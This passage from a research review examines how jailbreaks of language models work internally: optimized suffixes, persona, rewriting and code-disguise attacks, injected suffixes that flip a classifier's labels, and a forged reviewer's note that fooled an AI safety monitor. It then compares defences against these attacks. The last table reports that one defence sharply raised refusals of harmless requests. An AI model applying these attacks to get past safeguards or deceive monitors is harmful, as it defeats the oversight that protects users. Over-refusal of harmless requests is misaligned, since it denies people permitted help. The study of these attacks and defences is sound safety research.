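The head results come from one model, one wrapper and one set of requests. At least 230 of the 258 test requests had appeared in the team's earlier analyses, so they aren't a fresh sample. The patches' effect on normal use is unclear because the role-play had already badly damaged the model's answers to the harmless counterparts. Only 14.3% of these were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The patches also don't show that the heads work by changing the contrast at the assistant-start tokens, although that would be a natural explanation.

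Even so, the results show that readable role-play, like gibberish suffixes, depends on what attention heads write at the assistant-start tokens.

### Three attacks on a map of harm and refusal

Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of readable attack by measuring the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's message and the refusal signal at the end of the template. The persona attack came from DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known family of handwritten prompts. The rewriting attack was PAIR, in which another language model revises the request until the target complies. The third attack, CodeAttack, hides the request in a code-completion task. The table covers successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with the signals measured in layer 27 of 32.

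| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting by a model | Lower than for harmless requests | High | High |
| Code disguise | Low | Low | Moderate |

In the persona attack, as Chowdhury and colleagues found with other role-plays, the model's internal state reflects the harm, but the model still doesn't refuse. With the code disguise, the model's state is much like its state for a harmless request, so little in it triggers a refusal.

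The rewriting attack comes closest to convincing the model that a request is fine. Chua and colleagues think the rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded questions, which would explain why they look even less harmful than ordinary harmless requests. But the model complied even though the refusal signal was high, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress refusal before the answer begins.

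One possible explanation is that layer 27 is too late to control the answer. When Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusal in the same model, their edits worked best in layers 10 and 11. Chua and colleagues found that the two directions overlap most near that depth, so they are hard to measure separately where they may matter most.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the code disguise again looked harmless, but the persona and rewriting attacks produced moderate to high readings on both signals. Elsewhere, the same paper reports that rewriting pushed the harmfulness signal below zero in Qwen too, which is hard to reconcile with those readings.

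Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who first separated the two signals, built a detector from the model's internal harmfulness signal and tested it on persuasive jailbreaks. On Qwen2, it classified 75% of the prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Qwen2 therefore still represented most of these requests as harmful. "Persuasion" seems to cover at least two effects, since some prompts lower the model's estimate of the harm and others get an answer without changing it.

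During the answer, both signals return strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks, though too late to stop most of the harm, and only partly for the code disguise. The weaker return may have little to do with how the code disguise got through, because the model is probably writing code at that point, and harmful code may not resemble the prose answers used to find the directions.

### Signs of a message in an unreadable string

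The evidence on GCG so far roughly suggests that an optimized suffix lowers the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal high. This resembles the persona attack, but a string that only interfered with refusal would produce the same pattern.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies both adversarial phrasing and GCG suffixes by splitting the model's internal state into many features. When the model refused despite adversarial phrasing, its refusal features changed little. For suffixes, the researchers measured how much each added token suppressed the refusal features, and how much further clamping the harm features lowered them. Clamping made less difference when the suffix had already suppressed refusal more.

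That pattern suggests that a suffix weakens the influence of recognized harm on refusal, much as role-play seems to. A simpler possible explanation is that the suffix has already nearly turned off the refusal features, so clamping anything else can't reduce them much further.

A fall in the harmfulness signal would be more informative, provided that researchers measure it after the suffix, because the suffix can't affect the signal at the request's own tokens. They would also need to compare it with the signal after failed suffixes of the same length, because unusual tokens might lower the signal without disguising the request.

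The layer-15 heads could provide another comparison. If patching them also stopped a GCG suffix from working, the suffix and the readable scenario would share a step. That would be only modest evidence of a shared meaning, because these heads also react to changes in wording that barely affect meaning.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers the most specific candidate for detecting role-play, a direction that tracks how close a model's state is to its default Assistant character. In one conversation, the user first told Qwen3-32B to act as a broker of illegal financial information. The model's state began far from the Assistant end of the axis and drifted back as the user asked for ordinary explanations. When the researchers capped the initial shift, the model still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This single example shows that a model can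 take on a role without giving harmful help.

A suffix that suggested a role should cause a similar shift, and capping the shift should weaken the attack. The clearest test would be to attach the suffix to harmless requests. On a harmful request, the state might move along the axis just because the model is about to do something the Assistant normally wouldn't. The model would answer a harmless request anyway, so a shift away from the Assistant would be harder to explain unless the suffix had suggested another character.

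## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Copying and persuasion can both explain the same suffix, because copying is a claim about which circuit the suffix uses and persuasion is a claim about what it contains. For instance, a suffix might suggest a character for the model to play, and induction heads might then copy that character's name and turns of phrase into the answer. Finding that induction heads take part would therefore not rule out a message in the suffix, or vice versa.

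To separate the explanations, researchers need a test on which they predict different outcomes. The usual measure of how strongly a result supports explanation $A$ over explanation $B$ is the likelihood ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}.$$

Suppose that shuffling a suffix's tokens would break it 95% of the time if it carried a message and 99% of the time if it suppressed refusal directly. If the shuffled suffix fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the failure barely helps distinguish the two explanations.

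### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "direct suppression" means that the suffix weakens refusal without the model copying anything or interpreting a message.

| Test | Copying predicts | Persuasion predicts | Direct suppression predicts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the target's words from the suffix | Attack weakens | Attack survives if the message does | Little change | Run in part, mostly on tasks other than jailbreaks |
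| Paraphrase the suffix | Attack fails if the wording changes enough | Attack survives | Attack fails | Run on Vicuna |
| Shuffle the suffix's tokens | Attack usually fails | Attack usually fails | Attack usually fails | Run only on models that don't refuse |
| Disable induction heads | Attack fails | Attack survives | Attack survives | Proposed |
| Prefill the target opening | Suffix adds little | Suffix still helps | Suffix still helps | Run on Gemma 2 |
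| Transplant the assistant-start activations into a failed attack on the same request | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Run on Gemma 2 |
| Transplant only the suffix's effect into a harmless request | Out-of-place words of agreement appear | A role, tone or format appears | Answer barely changes | Proposed |

These predictions assume simple versions of each explanation. Copying might partly survive shuffling if attention heads raise the probability of any word they attend to. Persuasion, like copying, might depend on induction heads if those heads carry the persuasive message.

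Removing the target's words from a finished suffix is a poor test, because changing almost any token tends to break these strings. Running a new search with those words banned is a fairer test. Geiping and colleagues ran searches like this when they restricted the allowed characters, but most of their tasks did not involve harmful requests.

Paraphrasing and disabling induction heads would be especially informative if researchers ran both tests on the same suffixes. A suffix that fails when paraphrased but works without induction heads probably suppresses refusal directly. If it fails both tests, copying is more likely. If it works in both, the model must be using some content that the paraphrase preserved. If it works when paraphrased but needs induction heads, copying and persuasion would both be right for that suffix.

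So far, only paraphrasing has results. The experiment by Ji and colleagues suggests that most GCG strings don't contain a message that a paraphrase can preserve. The test under prefilling is evidence against the simplest version of copying but leaves persuasion and direct suppression equally plausible.

All three explanations predict that transplanting the assistant-start activations will work. To get a more informative test, researchers could isolate the change that the suffix makes by recording the activations for many harmful requests with and without it and averaging the difference. They could then add this average to a run with a harmless request. A harmless request gives the model nothing to refuse, so if the suffix affects only refusal, the answer should barely change. If the suffix conveys a role or a format, that should appear in the answer.

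### Instructions and surface patterns in Jev

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) directly tested whether suffixes act as instructions, using Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that makes decisions and writes no text. A developer gives Jev a question with fixed answer options, such as whether a text is about a company, and Jev returns a probability for each option. The question and the text to be judged go into separate fields, so Jev can distinguish the developer's words from the text.

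The researchers added a short suffix to each document and counted a flip when a confident, correct "yes" became "no". The suffixes could not name the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same. The test covered 264 documents in nine sets, and each set had its own question and suffix.

Liu and colleagues tested whether Jev follows the suffix as an instruction or responds to a surface pattern. The suffix's meaning should matter if Jev is following an instruction, whereas with a surface pattern, particular words in a particular order should shift the answer whatever they mean. They edited the suffixes and also tried adding a warning to the developer's question. The warning said that the text was only content to classify and that Jev should not follow instructions in it, including requests for a particular answer.

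| Version tested | Documents flipped |
|---|---|
| Original suffix | 46% |
| Answer word ("no" or "false") swapped for its opposite | 3% |
| The word "question" deleted | 4% |
| Answer word deleted | 0% |
| Answer word alone | 0% |
| Tokens shuffled | 0% |
| Original suffix, with the warning | 59% |

Most of these edits would also break an ordinary instruction, so they are weaker evidence for a surface pattern than they look. Shuffling usually destroys an instruction's meaning. An instruction to answer "no" also stops working if "no" is deleted, and replacing "no" with "yes" turns it into an instruction to give the answer Jev was already giving. Deleting "question" is a better test because that word requests nothing, although losing it could make a sentence harder to understand. Replacing the words with synonyms would be fairer still, because that should break a pattern of particular words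 but not an instruction.

The warning gives stronger evidence because its expected effect differs between the two explanations. If Jev were obeying the suffixes, telling it not to should have reduced the number of flipped documents, but that number rose from 122 to 155.

But this total combines two opposite results. In five of the nine sets, the suffix contains something like a complete question about whether the negative answer is right. The suffixes in the other four sets are less regular. Liu and colleagues also asked Jev each question in a second form, as a choice between "yes" and "no" instead of a judgement on whether a statement is true. An instruction to answer "no" should affect both forms, since Jev receives the same text for both.

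| Sets of documents | Documents | Flipped, original question | Flipped, with the warning | Flipped, asked as a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with a question-like suffix | 150 | 80 | 148 | 0 |
| Other four | 114 | 42 | 7 | 34 |

Instruction-following fails both tests for the five question-like suffixes. The warning made these suffixes work on almost every document, and they had no effect when Jev had to choose between two options. Liu and colleagues have good evidence for their view that the warning helped because it contains words, such as "question" and "label", that complete the pattern. On three of the sets, the suffix flipped no documents once "question" was deleted. With the warning added, the same shortened suffixes flipped 30, 27 and 19 of 30 documents. A warning with the same meaning but none of the shared words would be a useful further control.

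On the other four sets, both results matched what instruction-following predicts. The warning stopped most of the flips, and the suffixes worked on both forms of the question. One of these suffixes contains the words "override" and "instead", though it isn't a readable sentence. The evidence for a surface pattern is therefore good for five suffixes but weak for these four, which Jev may process as a kind of claim or correction.

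Jev also responded to a text that looks much more like persuasion. In a separate experiment, it judged whether AI agents' recorded actions were safe. The best suffix was a garbled reviewer's note saying that someone had checked the actions and found no harm. It flipped Jev's verdict to safe on 9 of 30 unsafe records, while neutral text of the same length hardly changed the scores. The false claim of authority came from the readable note that the search started with, and the search more than doubled that note's effect.

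Suffixes can work on new questions. One suffix, found on research papers, flipped 90–100% of the documents in five other sets. This doesn't separate the explanations, because an instruction to answer "no" would also work whatever the question was, though Liu and colleagues count it as further evidence for a surface pattern.

Unlike a chatbot, Jev doesn't refuse requests, so a suffix has no refusal to suppress. It also doesn't write answers, so it can't copy text into one. And it ignores plain commands in the text unusually well. Commands and forged answers flipped none of 10,240 decisions, even when the researchers repeated a command 30 times. Chat models learn to follow instructions in the user's message, so a suffix could more plausibly act as an instruction to them than to Jev.

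### One vector against many attacks

Readable and unreadable attacks might share a mechanism even if their texts have nothing in common. The best evidence for this comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, which came out before the study that linked suffix transfer to the refusal direction. For each kind of jailbreak, they measured how the attack changed a model's internal state at the end of the user's message, and averaged the change over many requests:

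$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_{\text{attack}}(x) - h_{\text{plain}}(x)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of requests, and $h$ is the state in a middle layer. Each request had a different GCG string, but the changes these strings caused in $h$ clustered, so independent searches had apparently found strings with similar internal effects.

The researchers then subtracted each vector from the model's state while it processed attacks that had worked, including attacks of other kinds. They gave all the vectors the same length and included a random one as a control. The table shows the share of attacks that still worked, averaged over 12 or 13 kinds of jailbreak.

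| Vector subtracted | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| From a persona prompt | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| From requests for a Wikipedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Random | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% |

A vector obtained from gibberish stopped every persona, style and fiction attack in the test sets. The vectors pointed in fairly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. So these attacks have something in common inside the model, but they may share only their last step.

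Suppose that a state has two coordinates, and the first is the strength of the refusal signal. A role-play changes the state by $(-5, 3)$ and a gibberish suffix changes it by $(-5, -3)$. The cosine similarity between the two changes is 16/34, or about 0.47, within the range that Ball and colleagues measured. Subtracting the suffix's vector during the role-play leaves a total change of

$$(-5, 3) - (-5, -3) = (0, 6).$$

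The refusal signal is back at full strength, so the role-play fails. The role-play's other effects remain, and the second coordinate is further from its starting point than before. In this example, the attacks share only their effect on refusal.

If subtracting a vector made the model refuse everything, it would also stop every attack, so it matters how the model responds to harmless requests under the same subtraction. Adding the refusal direction is known to make models refuse harmless requests. These vectors may contain a large component of that direction with the sign reversed, so subtracting them could have the same effect.

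### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained probes to predict, from a model's state at the last token of the prompt, whether an attempt would succeed. On methods seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

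The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probe on the omitted method. Accuracy was often at or below chance. The average for linear probes ranged from about 41% on Qwen2.5-7B to 79% on Ministral-8B, a model with little safety training. More flexible probes did not solve the problem of detecting unseen methods. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

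A probe can fail on a new attack even if the feature it found still matters. Suppose a linear probe predicts success whenever a score is above 0. A new kind of prompt might raise the score of every attempt, so that failures score about 2 and successes about 4. The probe would then predict that every attempt succeeds. If half of them did, its accuracy would be 50%, even though the score still separates the two groups perfectly. Measuring how well the scores rank successes above failures, without a fixed threshold, would distinguish this shift in scores from an absence of shared features.

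The probes had at least found something that affects behaviour. Kirch and colleagues used them to push the models' internal states toward predicted success or failure while the models responded to 100 plain harmful requests. Without a push, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Pushing with the most effective type of probe raised this to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%, depending on the direction. They acknowledge that shared features could exist in a form that their probes cannot detect.

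The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Subtracting a vector tests whether a shift in one direction can stop many attacks, while the probes test whether one cue can predict which prompts will succeed. If attacks begin differently but all end by weakening refusal, subtracting one vector could stop them all, while a probe trained on some attacks might rely on cues that are absent from others.

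### How attacks differ at individual heads

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, looked for a shared pattern in individual attention heads. They studied seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models, and measured how much each head's output $h$ directly favours a refusing first word over an agreeing one:

$$s = h \cdot u_{\text{Sorry}} - h \cdot u_{\text{Sure}}.$$

The model uses the vectors $u$ to turn its final state into a score for each word. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement on harmless ones. The table shows how active both heads were under attack. For the refusal head, 1 is the average on plain harmful requests, and for the agreement head, 1 is the average on harmless ones.

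| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Evolved readable prompt (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |

He and colleagues summarize their results as a general pattern in which jailbreaks suppress the parts of the model that produce refusal and strengthen the parts that produce agreement. In Llama-2-7B, however, GCG activates the agreement head but leaves the refusal head at full strength. Nested fiction changes both heads, and AutoDAN hardly affects the agreement head. These differences fit poorly with the idea that all the attacks work through a single mechanism.

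The GCG result may be compatible with the evidence that suffixes suppress the refusal direction, despite the apparent conflict, because the two measurements concern different things. A single late head can keep favouring "Sorry" while other heads contribute less to refusal, or while a stronger signal for "Sure" outweighs it. When He and colleagues translated the model's state into words at each layer for one GCG prompt, "Sure" and "Sorry" both appeared among the top predictions, and words of agreement clearly led only in the last few layers. In the other four models, GCG left the refusal head at between 73% and 99% of its usual activity.

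The scores count only a head's direct effect on the next word, so they miss heads that act by changing what later layers do. They also don't come from an intervention. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that researchers rarely test directly whether such scores identify the parts of a model that matter causally. Silencing the agreement head while a GCG suffix is in the prompt would show whether the attack depends on that head.

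He and colleagues also report that attacks with a larger effect on the heads make the prompt score as more harmless on a probe, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because they used the probe's direction to choose the words in the formula and then used those words to choose the heads.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If attacks differ this much, an average over many of them may not describe any single one well. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead look for the smallest internal change that makes one successful jailbreak fail.

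Their method compares a plain request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers. It breaks the model's internal state into features, each with its own direction $v$, and patches one feature at one token from the refused run into the successful run. To choose the patch, it estimates the effect of every possible one as

$$d = \big(\nabla_{h}\,\mathrm{KL} \cdot v\big)\,\big((h_{\text{refused}} - h_{\text{attack}}) \cdot v\big).$$

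The KL term measures how far the model's predictions for the first word are from those in the refused run. The left-hand factor estimates how quickly this distance changes along $v$, and the right-hand factor is the size of the patch. The method applies the patch with the most negative $d$, then recalculates everything before choosing the next one, because each patch can change the effect of the next.

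On Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight patches in early layers were enough on average to make the model start with the same word as its refusal. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine in its middle layers. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20 patches.

Kumar and Ahuja study one AutoDAN prompt, which tells Llama to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode" and then asks for help obtaining illegal firearms. Two patches in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at the template token that introduces the assistant. The other weakened a feature that responds to requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the role-play prompt worked partly by weakening the model's reaction to harm and partly by making the request look like a programming task.

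The layer 3 result for the same prompt is harder to explain. Refusal returned after five patches, but the fifth strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted the feature. A label based on the texts that activate a feature can misdescribe the feature's effect.

A control raises another doubt about how literally to take these explanations. The two prompts have different lengths, so the method must match each token in the jailbreak with one in the plain request. Matching tokens within the user's message at random worked about as well as matching them in order or by similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in the plain request carry a similar safety signal. If so, a patch may add this signal back wherever it has a large effect, without undoing what the jailbreak did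 at that token.

The method would still be useful for comparing a gibberish suffix with a readable jailbreak of the same request. If the same few features restored refusal in both, the attacks would probably share some internal steps. Including failed suffixes in the comparison would help rule out features that respond to any strange text.

### Backup heads, damaged models and misleading scores

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model has redundant components. If researchers disable the strongest induction heads and a suffix still works, copying may play no part in the attack, or other heads may have taken over the copying. *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t* found similar redundancy in refusal. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, some refusal-related features stay inactive until an experimenter suppresses others.

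Researchers can check for backup heads by giving the ablated model a repeated random sequence. If the model can still continue the sequence, the ablation has not removed copying, and the suffix's success is only weak evidence against the copying explanation. A list of ordinary words would work less well for this test because concept heads can copy those too.

An ablation can also stop an attack by damaging the model. Ball and colleagues saw this with their random vector, which cut the success of one persona attack on Qwen1.5-14B to 30%. The model was producing fragments of a few words that did not answer the question, rather than refusing.

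Harmless requests give an estimate of how much damage to expect. Suppose that an ablation reduces harmful answers under attack from 80% to 35%, which looks like a large and specific effect. If useful answers to harmless requests also fall from 95% to 40%, and the damage affects both kinds of request equally, we would expect the attack to succeed

$$80\% \times \frac{40}{95} \approx 34\%$$

of the time from the damage alone. Almost nothing would be left for the disabled heads to explain. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads is a weaker check, because induction heads may matter more for ordinary answers than typical heads do.

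Counting an answer as compliance whenever it contains no refusal phrase can bias a test towards one explanation, because it exaggerates how much a suffix achieves by suppressing refusal alone. This method can also count answers that only repeat the request. Ball and colleagues dropped one attack from their Qwen tests after reading the answers and finding that the model often just repeated the harmful question.

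A score based on an answer's opening phrases can also count a successful attack as a failure, when the model refuses first and complies later. He and colleagues found many such answers, including some elicited by AutoDAN, in which the refusal signal was strong at the start and faded as the model kept writing.

Using only the first word takes less computation but is less reliable. Kumar and Ahuja found that the refusal and the successful jailbreak began with the same word in 10.0% of their pairs for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma 2. In one pair, both began with "I" because the jailbreak had asked for writing exercises numbered with Roman numerals. The method had almost nothing to correct in such a pair, since the first word was already the same in both runs. A judge that reads the whole answer avoids this problem, but Kumar and Ahuja noticed that theirs sometimes labelled successful jailbreaks of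 this kind as harmless.

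## Defences that limit a string's influence on the answer

The competing explanations suggest different defences. Changing a suffix's tokens should stop it if it depends on those exact tokens, and weakening attention at the assistant-start tokens should stop it if it depends on that attention. Neither defence requires knowing whether the string means anything.

### Filters for improbable text

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model finds too improbable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

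$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 30. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

A filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt can miss a short string. For example, a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000, next to 20 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 30, gives the prompt a perplexity of about 390. With 200 tokens of ordinary text, the prompt's perplexity drops to about 48. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes a windowed filter that avoids this problem by scoring the prompt in short chunks.

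Even a windowed filter has nothing to detect in a fluent role-play. It should stop most gibberish but let most readable jailbreaks through, regardless of how either kind of text affects the model internally.

### Smoothing and paraphrasing

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, relies on optimized strings being fragile. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most of the answers are harmful, it returns a harmful one. Otherwise it returns a harmless one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that inserting characters or overwriting a block, at a rate of 10% of the suffix, can reduce attack success below 1%.

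SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee applies only if the suffix is "$k$-unstable". *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) defines a suffix as $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters are changed. This condition is strict, since a single version with $k$ or more changes that still works would violate it.

Voting amplifies whatever most copies do. If each of ten copies has an independent 20% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that more than half do is about 0.6%. If the chance per copy is 80%, as it might be for a role-play prompt that still works with a few typos, the chance that more than half do rises to about 97%.

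In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the filter and SmoothLLM against GCG and against AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 28% | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | GCG | 7% | 3% | 1% |
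| Llama-3-8B | AutoDAN | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Vicuna-13B | GCG | 71% | 9% | 2% |
| Vicuna-13B | AutoDAN | 49% | 49% | 46% |

The filter never stopped AutoDAN. SmoothLLM stopped it only on Llama-3, so some readable attacks are fragile too. One of the study's other suffix attacks, which uses random search, also kept its success rates of 77–94% against the filter. That attack usually places its suffix in a long handwritten prompt, which may have lowered the average.

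WildGuard, a classifier that judges what a prompt asks for, limited all five attacks in the study to a success rate of 4% or less. However, the attackers had not tried to fool the classifier, and GCG can find strings that fool classifiers too.

Paraphrasing changes the wording more thoroughly than typos do. Ji and colleagues found that it weakened GCG more than it weakened readable attacks. They built a defence from seven kinds of rewriting, including summaries and spelling corrections. A small network chooses the rewrites for each prompt, and a vote among the model's answers to them decides the outcome. Without a defence, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, the rewriting attack, succeeded on every request to Vicuna-13B. With this defence, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests, AutoDAN on 26% and PAIR on 20%.

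When the prompt was an attack, the network mostly selected summarizing or reformatting. A summary can leave out the fictional scenario that a role-play depends on, so this defence can stop a readable attack by removing part of its message. The defence did little harm to ordinary use. With it, Vicuna satisfied 44.2% of the constraints in a set of ordinary instructions, compared with 46.8% without a defence and 18.7% with a version of SmoothLLM that swaps characters.

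In those tests, the attack prompts came from searches against the undefended model. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model, its success rate rose from 20% to 34%. When the defence was simple paraphrasing, it rose from 36% to 70%, close to the 76% it achieved with no defence. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt.

Du and colleagues' own defence, TrapSuffix, fine-tunes the model so that the search for a suffix drifts towards rare "trap" tokens, which either make the attack fail or reveal it. They report an average attack success rate of 1%, but they count a jailbreak as stopped if its suffix contains a trap token. In about 1,500 attempts, the model gave 124 harmful answers (roughly 8%), 15 of them to suffixes without a trap token. The defence still worked when the attacker knew all the trap tokens, but that test used only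 GCG and 25 requests to one model.

### Readable jailbreaks on recent models

Pratap and colleagues tested several of these defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 readable jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and did not adapt them to the defences. The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence and ranged from 10.7% to 16.0% with the five defences for single prompts. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the 13.3% average comes from the other two, Phi-4 at 24% and Granite 4.1 at 56%.

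Small differences in these results are weak evidence about the defences. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 checks, so it can't have stopped any attacks. The measured attack success rate on Phi-4 was still 11% with the filter and 24% without it, so the gap must have some other cause, such as randomness in the model's answers. Pratap and colleagues blame SmoothLLM for a rise from 24% to 38% on the same model. SmoothLLM's majority vote could cause such a rise, but 14 points is hardly larger than the 13-point gap measured with the inactive filter.

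They also tested Erase-and-Check, which deletes more and more tokens from the end of a prompt and gives each shortened version to a safety filter. If the prompt is a harmful request plus a suffix, one of the deletions leaves only the request, which the filter should recognize as harmful. Readable jailbreaks succeeded equally often whether the defence could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In all 1,800 tests, the filter gave every shortened version of a prompt the same label. These prompts apparently had no ending that hid the harm from the filter.

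### Suppressing the largest contributions of attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues based a defence on the attention takeover. Using their dominance score, they had found that a GCG suffix supplies most of what attention adds just before the answer. The defence weakens the strongest contributions at that point and does not need to identify the suffix first.

The model computes a contribution $Y_{i \to j}^{(\ell,h)}$ from each user token $i$ to each assistant-start token $j$, for every layer $\ell$ and head $h$. The defence ranks these contributions by their attention weights, selects the top 1%, and replaces each with

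$$Y_{i \to j}^{\prime(\ell,h)} = 0.1\, Y_{i \to j}^{(\ell,h)}.$$

The other 99% still carry information from the user's message, which is probably why the quality of ordinary answers drops so little. The table includes scores on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to open-ended instructions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
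| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

Unlike knockout, this defence weakens the suffix's contribution without increasing a head's attention to the request, yet the attack still usually fails. The suffix therefore probably weakens refusal by doing more than taking attention from the request. This evidence is only suggestive, because reducing one contribution makes the others relatively larger, and later layers may respond to that.

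Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence only on GCG attacks, using about 1,500 fixed prompts. Role-play also works through attention at the assistant-start tokens, so the defence might weaken it too. A GCG string placed before the request is a harder case because it can succeed while attention stays mostly on the request.

### Setting safety heads against continuation heads

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* turns its two groups of attention heads, which the researchers had found by silencing heads during a handwritten jailbreak, into a defence called head competition steering. At each step of the answer, the model runs three times. One run is normal, one amplifies the safety heads and one amplifies the continuation heads. If $z$ is the list of scores that a run gives to the possible next tokens, the defence uses

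$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose that the normal run scores "Sure" at 5 and "Sorry" at 4, the safety run scores them at 3 and 6, and the continuation run at 6 and 3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "Sure" falls to 3.5 and "Sorry" rises to 5.5, so the model starts to refuse. Tokens that both amplified runs score equally keep their normal scores.

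The method takes a lot of compute because it runs the model three times per token, so Deng and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate the steered one with one run per token. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two columns give jailbreak success on two sets of harmful requests. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Version | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
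|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36% | 68% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Steering with random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| Steering with the chosen heads | 9% | 7% | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained copy | 8% | 5% | 74.1 | 71.9 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 18% | 11% | 70.6 | 59.2 |

The choice of heads clearly matters for safety, but most of the loss on IFEval also appeared with random heads, so much of it comes from the steering method itself. The trained copy avoids nearly all of this loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering lowered the two success rates from 26% to 11% and from 58% to 10%, but ordinary fine-tuning did equally well or slightly better on both. Steering's main advantage over fine-tuning on that model was a smaller loss of general ability.

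Deng and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on one handwritten jailbreak and tested the defence only on that jailbreak, so it may not work against optimized suffixes or role-play.

### A fix built around one attack

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tested whether a defence against one attack carries over to another. They started with an attack that puts a harmful request in the past tense, so it reads like a question about history. To find the attention heads responsible, they compared requests that succeeded only in the past tense with requests that the model refused in both tenses. Some heads mattered only in the successful cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on some of these heads could tell past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy.

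Silencing the vulnerable heads reduced the attack's success by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. The full defence, ASGuard, first learns how much to strengthen or weaken each channel of each head's output so that the model refuses. It then fine-tunes the whole model on refusals with these adjustments in place, and removes the adjustments afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads.

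| Model | Past-tense attack success | Refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% |

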